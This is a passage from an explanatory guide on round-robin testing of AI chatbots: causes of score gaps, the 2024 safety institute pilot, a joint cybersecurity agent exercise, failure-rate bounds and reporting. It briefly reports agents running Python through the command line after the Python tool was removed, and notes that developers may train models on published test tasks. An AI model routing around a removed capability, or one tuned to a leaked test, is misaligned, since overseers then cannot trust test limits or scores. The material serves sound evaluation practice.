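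Testers should rescore the existing answers before rerunning the test. If Ana's team had started by running Ben's prompts and scoring the answers with its own program, its score might have risen from 90% to 96%. The team would have concluded that Ben's prompts were better, when those prompts had only produced answers its program could read.

### Changing one factor at a time

The testers now know that Carla's prompt is responsible, but not which part of it matters. Her prompt asks whether she will get the whole bill back instead of how much she can claim, and it also mentions a colleague. The testers can remove the remark about the colleague from Carla's prompt and add it to Ana's. If removing it fixes Carla's answer and adding it breaks Ana's, the remark is very probably the cause. If only one of the changes has an effect, the remark matters only in combination with something else in the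 prompt.

Testers can easily change two things at once without noticing. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes an exam held in a chat, which one model graded turn by turn. When a different model graded the complete transcripts, it gave the same grade in only 14 of 40 cases. Both the model and the grading procedure had changed, so the researchers had the original model grade the complete transcripts too. They found that the procedure had caused the difference, not the model.

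When testers change one factor at a time, the effects they measure can also add up to more than the whole gap. Suppose Ana's team asks for a detailed explanation with an output limit of 300 tokens and gets 60% correct. Ben's team asks only for the amount, with a limit of 2,000, and gets 90%. Either raising Ana's limit or asking for a shorter answer would close the 30-point gap, because answers get cut off only when a long explanation meets a low limit. Measured separately, the two changes would seem to account for 60 points. With two suspected factors, it is best to test all four combinations.

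### The 2024 pilot exercise

In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore carried out the best-documented search for why testers' results differed (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that is now old. Their aim was to learn how to test a model jointly, so they chose public benchmarks that were probably too easy for it. Technical staff met every week, recorded their choices of settings and prompts, and used two testing platforms.

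On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore even used the same eight examples. Their scores nevertheless differed by more than five points:

| Institute | First score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% | unchanged |
| US | 96.4% | unchanged |

The institutes exchanged their code and saved output and read the transcripts together. They found two causes: their programs extracted the final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the US score. The institutes do not say how much each cause contributed. Rescoring Singapore's original answers would have shown how much of the gap came from extraction, and most of the rest would have come from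 the length limit.

A gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and the US. The published margins, 0.6 points for the UK and 0.5 for the US, match one standard error for the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. If the two results were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 20. Because both institutes used the same problems, they could learn more by comparing answers problem by problem. The UK used different worked examples, which may also have had a small effect.

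The institutes also used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. This time they deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the results would change:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

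The US had also spent extra time improving its prompt for this test. The 9.4-point gap between the US and the UK shows that the choice of prompt can matter a lot, but not which part of the prompt made the difference. Two more runs would help separate the effects, one with reasoning and basic instructions and one with detailed instructions but no reasoning.

Scoring may also explain part of this gap. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of the answer's words that match the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model gives). If the reference answer is "450 euros", the reply "450 euros" scores 1, but "You can claim 450 euros" scores only 0.57, because its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 1. Detailed instructions that produce shorter answers can therefore raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the text.

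The gap on GSM8K was an error to remove, because nobody had meant to test extraction rules or output limits, and 89.9% was misleading as a measure of the model's mathematical ability. The gap on SQuAD2.0 is worth reporting because the institutes chose their prompts deliberately, and real users also differ in how much guidance they give. The institutes published each score with its prompting method instead of averaging the three to 77.8, which would have hidden this gap.

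In a round-robin test, a difference between testers' results can be an error or a finding, depending on its cause. If Ben's own script cuts off answers after 300 tokens, his low score is an error. But if the company's app cuts off every employee's answers at that length, the limit is part of the product, and the organiser should report it.

### Changing settings in a joint cybersecurity test

In the third joint exercise, the changes were planned in advance. For its cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models as agents. Seah and colleagues report that the agents attempted 40 professional-level security puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark.

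The institutes first checked that their setups matched by running a shared baseline with a temperature of 0.7, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts per task. Each institute then changed different factors: the temperature, the token budget, the agent's instructions or its tools. They kept everything else constant, except that they tested the new instructions at a temperature of 1.0. They ran a second baseline at that temperature to separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the temperature.

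Most changes had no clear effect on the success rate, but higher temperatures lowered it for one model. The other model may have been less sensitive because its settings excluded unlikely tokens at every temperature. To test that explanation, the institutes would have to give both models the same restriction and vary the temperature again. The results are weak evidence that the other changes don't matter, because the confidence intervals were wide and the institutes tried only two alternative sets of instructions.

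Repeated attempts were essential because outcomes varied between attempts at the same task. On Intercode, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the tasks, and the other model did so for 57%. If an agent succeeds at a task half the time, two attempts under identical conditions will have different outcomes half the time. A tester who changed a setting and tried such a task once more could easily mistake chance for an effect of the setting.

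The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five. That result applies to averages over dozens of tasks. To find out why a single prompt fails, testers need more runs, such as the 20 in the example with Ana and Carla.

The exercise also shows why testers should change a suspected factor instead of only looking for it in the logs. On Cybench, doubling one model's token budget to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, even though the model had used up the original budget in about 81% of its failures. It had mostly been repeating steps without making progress. On GSM8K, however, raising the output limit did fix the problem.

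Testers also need to check that a change took effect. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, Python itself was still installed, and the agents often ran it through the command line. The experiment therefore showed only what happens when Python is harder to reach.

Comparing testers' results can't reveal an error they all share. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file's real name was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this mistake. Since the institutes had the same task text, they could have agreed on a success rate that was too low. Someone has to read the failed attempts even when the testers' scores match.

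### When to agree on methods and when to leave testers free

Agreeing on methods in advance prevents accidental differences like those on GSM8K. But if the organiser also fixes the prompts, the test can't show how much results depend on users' wording. If the three institutes had agreed on one prompt for SQuAD2.0, their scores might have matched, and nobody would have learned that the choice of prompt could change the result by nine points.

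Testers should use the same methods wherever a difference could not affect a real user. For example, employees never see the program that extracts an amount from the chatbot's answer, so all testers should use the same one. They should also use the same pass criteria, treat missing answers the same way and keep records in the same format.

If the aim is to learn how the model serves users, testers should be free to choose anything that users would decide themselves, including their wording, the facts they mention and whether they ask for an explanation. If an organiser finds that Carla's remark about her colleague causes wrong answers, a version without the remark is useful for diagnosis, but it should not replace her original in the main results.

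If testers instead want to know whether this month's version of the chatbot is better than last month's, they should give both versions the same prompts. They can still write the prompts independently, as long as they save them and reuse them word for word.

A third aim is to find out how well a model can perform. Identical prompts can be unfair for this purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests letting evaluators improve their prompts on one set of questions and report results only on a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total. Otherwise, a team could keep adjusting its prompt until it happened to fit the test questions.

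Some choices, such as the app version, are harder to classify. The version is not part of anyone's wording, but employees do have different versions. An organiser can run the shared tasks on one fixed version and let testers use their own apps in the free part. The shared tasks then show how much wording matters when everyone uses the same model, and the free part shows what people encounter in practice.

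The organiser should decide all this before the test, because people look harder for errors in a score that stands out. Singapore's low score prompted a search that found mistakes. But if Singapore's program had been too lenient and its output limit too low, the two errors could have cancelled out and left a score that looked normal. The organiser should apply the same checks to every tester, including those whose results agree, and keep the original scores next to the corrected ones, as the institutes did with Singapore's 89.9%.

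## What the results can and cannot establish, and how to report them

Suppose the organiser has corrected the scoring errors and confirmed that Carla's remark about her colleague leads the chatbot to promise 510 euros. The company will want to know more than that, such as how many employees will get a wrong promise and whether another chatbot would be safer. These conclusions need different evidence:

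| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The failure exists | One saved exchange that people have checked |
| It recurs | New runs of the same prompt |
| It affects many users | Several testers who found it independently and who resemble the users |
| It occurs at a given rate in ordinary use | A random sample of real prompts |
| The model is free of it | No test can establish this, only an upper limit on the rate |
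| One model is more reliable than another | The same prompts, scoring and dates for both, and a difference too large to be chance |

### From one failure to a rate

A verified failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however odd the prompt was. Reruns show whether the failure recurs, but only for that prompt. If Carla gets the wrong promise in 14 of 20 new chats, the failure rate of her prompt is probably between 46% and 88%. Her reruns don't measure how often the model fails on prompts that don't mention a colleague.

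To claim that a failure affects many users, the organiser has to count testers instead of runs. If 4 of 12 testers found it with their own prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who would find it is about 10% to 65%. This interval assumes that the testers are like a random sample of users.

The overall failure rate in a round-robin test is not the rate in ordinary use, because the organiser chose the tasks. In the earlier invented table, the chatbot failed 7 of 15 runs on the hotel bill, 1 of 15 on the taxi fare and 14 of 15 on the lost receipt, or 49% overall. Suppose the company's logs show that 70% of real questions are about taxis, 20% about hotels and 10% about lost receipts. Weighting the three failure rates accordingly gives

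0.7 × 1/15 + 0.2 × 7/15 + 0.1 × 14/15 ≈ 23%

This corrects the mix of tasks but not the wording. People who volunteer to test a chatbot may enjoy looking for oddities, and they know that someone will read what they type, so they may write stranger prompts than ordinary users do. The shared core limits this effect because volunteers there can choose only how to ask about a problem. Comparing their prompts with those in real usage logs shows how much the two differ. If a third of the volunteers' prompts contain a trick question and hardly any in the logs do, the test probably overstates the failure rate.

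The best evidence for a failure rate is a random sample of real conversations, which the organiser may use only with the users' permission. If the organiser draws one conversation from each of 200 employees and finds the failure in 20 of them, the rate is about 10%, with an interval from 6% to 15%. But a log contains only what the employee typed. If Ben never mentioned the nightly rate, the scorer may not know what the company owed him. People who gave up on the chatbot last month are also missing from this month's logs. The logs are therefore better than the shared core for measuring how often a known failure occurs, but worse for establishing whether an answer is right.

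### When nobody finds a failure

Suppose testers make 600 independent runs and every answer passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.5%, so a higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this 95% upper bound (3/600 = 0.5%), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

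As in the variance calculation, however, runs by the same tester are not independent. Suppose 30 testers ran 20 prompts each. The correlation ρ between results from the same tester is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a tester's prompts all pass or all fail together. With *m* prompts per tester, the effective number of runs is

600 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, this is 600/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 125, and the upper bound is 3/125 = 2.4%, almost five times as high as before. Spreading the same 600 prompts over more people lowers it:

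| Testers | Prompts each | Effective number | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 60 | 10 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 120 | 5 | 333 | 0.9% |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.5% |

The organiser cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because there is nothing to correlate. The organiser has to take a value from an earlier exercise or from other failures, and should show how much the bound depends on it. With 30 testers, the bound is 1.0% at a correlation of 0.05 and 5.3% at 0.5. Repeated runs of one prompt are usually even more alike than different prompts from one tester, so 120 prompts run five times each give less information than 600 prompts run once. If the scorers recognise only 80% of failures, that also raises a bound of 2.4% to 3.0%.

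All these figures apply only to users like the testers. Suppose the 30 testers wrote in English, but a tenth of the company's questions arrive in Polish, and the chatbot gets every Polish question wrong. The test would find no failures and give an upper bound of 2.4%, while the true failure rate would be at least 10%. A larger test with the same kind of tester would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong figure. The bound also applies only to the tasks in the test.

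Testers can share a blind spot. People who work in the same office, for example, may not think to ask the model about breakfast because they all know that the company includes it in the room rate. Sampled logs and users' complaints after the launch can reveal what the testers all left out. In a report on monitoring AI systems in use, NIST (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on tracking incidents, so an organiser who wants to use these sources will find few established methods.

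No number of clean runs will bring the bound down to zero. If a company can't accept even a few wrong promises a month, it should have ordinary software calculate the amount and use the chatbot only to pass it on.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

If 12 testers all get the same answer, that answer may still be wrong. Cekic and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Suárez and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered yes–no questions about root canal treatment at different times over ten days. Its answers were 85.44% consistent, but only 57.33% were correct, compared with about half for coin tosses.

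Kilimci, Başer Can and Tanalp (2026), in *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots*, found a smaller gap with ChatGPT-4o, a later model that is also old by now. They asked it 25 yes–no questions based on a European guideline, from two accounts and at three times of day. Its answers were 98.9% consistent and 83% to 85% correct, so it repeated most of its mistakes.

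Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. İlgenli, Avcı and Köse (2026), in *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots*, put 26 open-ended questions to five chatbots nine times each, in three sessions on each of three days. They found no significant difference in accuracy between Gemini 2.5 Pro and ScholarGPT. But Gemini's scores agreed better from day to day, with a weighted kappa of 0.69 to 0.73 against 0.46 to 0.59. (Weighted kappa treats a small difference between two scores as less serious than a large one.)

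When a question has one right answer and two answers to it differ, at least one of them must be wrong. If Ana's and Ben's answers differ on 20 of 100 such questions, at least 20 of their 200 answers are wrong, even if nobody knows which. On the 80 questions where they agree, anywhere from 0 to 160 answers could be wrong.

For that reason, the shared core needs tasks whose answers the organiser has worked out in advance. Before testing any chatbot, İlgenli and colleagues listed the points that a good answer to each question should contain. If every tester fails the same task, the organiser should recheck the answer key before blaming the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Grading errors made some agents look overconfident when they had solved the task. When the researchers used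 only tasks they had verified, almost all agents predicted their own success more accurately.

### How firm is a ranking?

Small differences between models' scores are often meaningless. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for the first score is 74% to 89%, so the second model may be no better. Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive than comparing intervals, but it still wouldn't show that the second model is better. The clearest possible result would be that the second model got the same 83 questions right and four more. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favor the same model one time in eight by chance.

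In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open-weight models by repeatability and then checked whether the ranking could be trusted. Each model listed the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, two to five times. For every pair of runs, Sarkar calculated the overlap between the lists the same way Sauro did for pairs of usability teams. The models' averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.96, where 1 means identical lists.

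Sarkar used a *bootstrap* to test how much the ranking depended on the choice of prompts, repeatedly drawing prompts at random from the original set, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and ranking the models again each time. In 10,000 draws, the model in last place stayed there 99% of the time, and the one above it kept its place 86% of the time. The models in first and second place each kept their positions in only 68% of draws, and the four in the middle in 27% to 48%. The ranking could therefore identify the worst model but not the best. The top model's average came from only three prompts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

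The ranking also depended on an unrecorded rule that Sarkar used to choose which results to keep when a model had received the same prompt in more than one round of testing. Preferring the round with the larger budget and preferring the earliest round are both reasonable, but switching between them changed the results of four of the eight models. The share of cases in which a model listed exactly the same parts every time was 27.6% under one rule and 20.5% under the other. Sarkar's first comparison of the rules was wrong because it replaced the figures for one model instead of applying each rule to every model.

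Another conclusion may have come from a fault in the testing software. An earlier version of the study claimed that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the software timed out after 60 seconds and recorded a connection failure, which is likely when a model reasons at length. The provider had withdrawn the models by then, so Sarkar could not confirm the explanation and retracted the claim. Of the seven claims and assumptions in the audit, only the one about last place remained strongly supported.

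Sarkar notes that a single case on a specialised task can't show how common such problems are. The case was also not a round-robin test, since one researcher sent identical inputs. The organiser can easily adapt the bootstrap by resampling testers instead of prompts, keeping all of each tester's answers together and recalculating both models' scores each time. If 12 testers gave the same prompts to two chatbots and the first chatbot leads in 99% of the resamples, its lead is probably real for users like them. If it leads in 68%, the organiser should report that the test did not show which chatbot was better. With only five testers, this method tends to understate the uncertainty.

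### Results that expire

Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July, the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models, including the top-ranked one. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available. Nobody can repeat the ranking, and Sarkar could audit it only because the study had saved 293 complete outputs instead of just the scores.

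Another reason to save full answers with their dates is that the model may change. If the model label or the answers to the reference prompts change, the old results may describe a product that employees no longer use. A retest can start with part of the shared core, such as one saved prompt from each tester for every task. If the pass rate and the differences between testers are similar, the old report is still a reasonable guide. Otherwise, the organiser needs to repeat the exercise, preferably with some new testers, because the new version may fail in ways that the old prompts don't trigger.

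### What a report should contain

Readers need enough detail to judge which of the conclusions the results support:

| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Testers | Number, recruitment, languages, experience, payment and any ties to the developer |
| Briefing | The full text, with any examples the testers saw |
| Configuration | Model label, host, app or API, settings, memory, tools and dates, with "not disclosed" where necessary |
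| Prompts | All of them, or a selection and the reason for it |
| Runs | Number per prompt, missing answers and reruns |
| Scoring | Criteria, who or what scored, original scores before any discussion, and checks on judge models |
| Failures | Verified failures with counts and saved exchanges, and unverified reports in a separate list |
| Analysis choices | Exclusions, merging rules, thresholds and anything decided after seeing the results |

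Unverified reports belong in the document because some may describe rare failures. Leaving them out would make the chatbot look safer than the evidence supports, while mixing them with the verified reports would make it look less safe than the evidence supports.

Analysis choices that are easy to overlook can change the reported accuracy. Kilimci and colleagues left out 24 of 300 answers as unclear. Their tables show 232 correct answers, which is 84% of the answers they kept (83.3% in the paper) but 77% of all 300. They reported the result both ways, so readers can choose the figure they need. A dentist who wants to know how often the chatbot will help needs the 77% figure.

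Reports also often omit the raters' original scores. In a study by İlgenli and colleagues, two dentists scored every answer without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers kept only the agreed scores, so they could not calculate how often the dentists had initially agreed.

No reporting standard covers round-robin tests. İlgenli and colleagues followed CHART, a reporting statement for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026 covers only automated evaluations, mainly ready-made tests of what a model can do. It excludes the interpretation of results, red teaming and the design of new evaluations. Its advice on records is still useful. It recommends that evaluators label each log with the purpose of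 the run, so that trial answers don't end up in the final results. It also describes *preregistration*, in which evaluators agree on their experiments, and even draft the report, before they start testing the model. Readers can then see which analysis choices came later.

The US guidance has a similar scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual questions as well as averages, to release transcripts and to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers wanted it to also recommend reporting the variation between runs and the severity of failures. When they read τ-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation,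 which accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

A shared file format would make exercises easier to compare. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, together with a public collection of results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the four blocks in each record: who produced the result and how, which model they tested and through which service, what settings they used, and how to interpret the scores. Evaluators can attach the individual prompts and answers. They can leave fields blank, and the format can mark that information as missing. If two evaluations of the same model conflict, both stay in the collection.

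Settings are often missing here too, and model providers named the platform that served their model in only 2% of cases. The format works best for automated text evaluations of a single model and only partly supports tests based on human preferences. A round-robin organiser could use it to record the configuration and scores, but would probably have to add fields for the testers and the briefing.

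The results from the 30 testers in the earlier example would support a conclusion like this: "In the first week of November, 30 English-speaking office staff sent the chatbot 600 prompts about 20 travel problems, and none of the answers promised too much. Among similar staff with similar problems, the failure rate is probably below 2.4%, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same person." Concluding that "the chatbot handles hotel claims reliably" would go too far.

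### Publishing prompts without spoiling the test

Full publication lets others check the scoring and rerun the test, but the prompts may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass without being better at similar tasks. ISED recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to keep part of a test set private. How much to withhold is still under debate. ISED argues that only withholding a large share would reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. Some evaluators publish no test data in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes one such programme at NIST, which will begin with models that interpret images.

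Withheld tasks can also reveal a leak. Suppose the organiser publishes 10 of the 20 shared tasks, chosen at random, and the chatbot passes 74% of runs on those and 76% on the other ten. A year later, a new version passes 93% on the published tasks and 78% on the private ones. The tasks haven't changed, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the new gap. The developer has probably trained the model on the published tasks or adjusted it to fit them, and the 78% is the better guide to how it will handle new questions.

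Round-robin tests are less vulnerable to memorisation than fixed benchmarks because new testers can write new prompts for a published task. A model that has memorised Carla's wording gains little from it when another tester words the task differently. New wording doesn't help if the model has learned the answer to the task, so the organiser should also change the amounts and dates. Unpublished prompts still reach the provider's servers when testers use them, so the organiser needs to check whether the service uses conversations for training.

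Some prompts should stay private for other reasons. Testers may have pasted in real bills, and the organiser must remove any names on them. If a tester found a way to make the chatbot reveal other employees' claims, publishing the prompt would teach readers to do the same. ISED suggests different levels of detail for different audiences. The developer gets the full exchange, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get sensitive details under suitable controls, and the public gets a description that doesn't let anyone reconstruct the method.

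### Turning failures into regression tests

A *regression test* is a check that developers repeat after every change to make sure an old fault has not returned. A verified failure from a round-robin test makes a good one. The developer saves Carla's exact prompt, the configuration and the pass criteria, and sets the number of runs according to how often the prompt used to fail. If it failed in 70% of runs, three passes in a row would happen only about 3% of the time (0.3³) if the fault were unchanged. If it failed in 10%, the developer needs 29 passes in a row for similar confidence.

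The set also needs cases where the old answer was correct. Three nights at 140 euros are within the limit, so an employee with that bill should get all 420 euros back. If the developer stops the false promises by telling the chatbot never to approve a whole bill, the prompt about this bill will fail even though Carla's passes.

Fixing the reported prompt does little to show that the developer has fixed the underlying failure. The developer could add an instruction to ignore what colleagues received, and Carla's prompt might then pass 20 times out of 20. But another employee may write that a manager approved the full amount, or that the company paid the same bill last year. To find out whether the fix covers those cases, the organiser asks people who have not seen Carla's prompt to write, say, 20 new ones in which someone expects too much for any reason. If nine of them still produce a false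 promise, the underlying failure remains even though Carla's prompt now passes. The hidden instruction that Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues used against premature medical advice was a partial fix of this kind.

After using the nine failing prompts to improve the chatbot, the developer can add them to the regression tests, but they no longer show how well the chatbot handles unfamiliar wording. The next check needs new prompts, just as evaluators who tune their prompts need separate questions for the final results. A perfect regression score means that the known failures have not come back, but the failure rate among employees can still be high.
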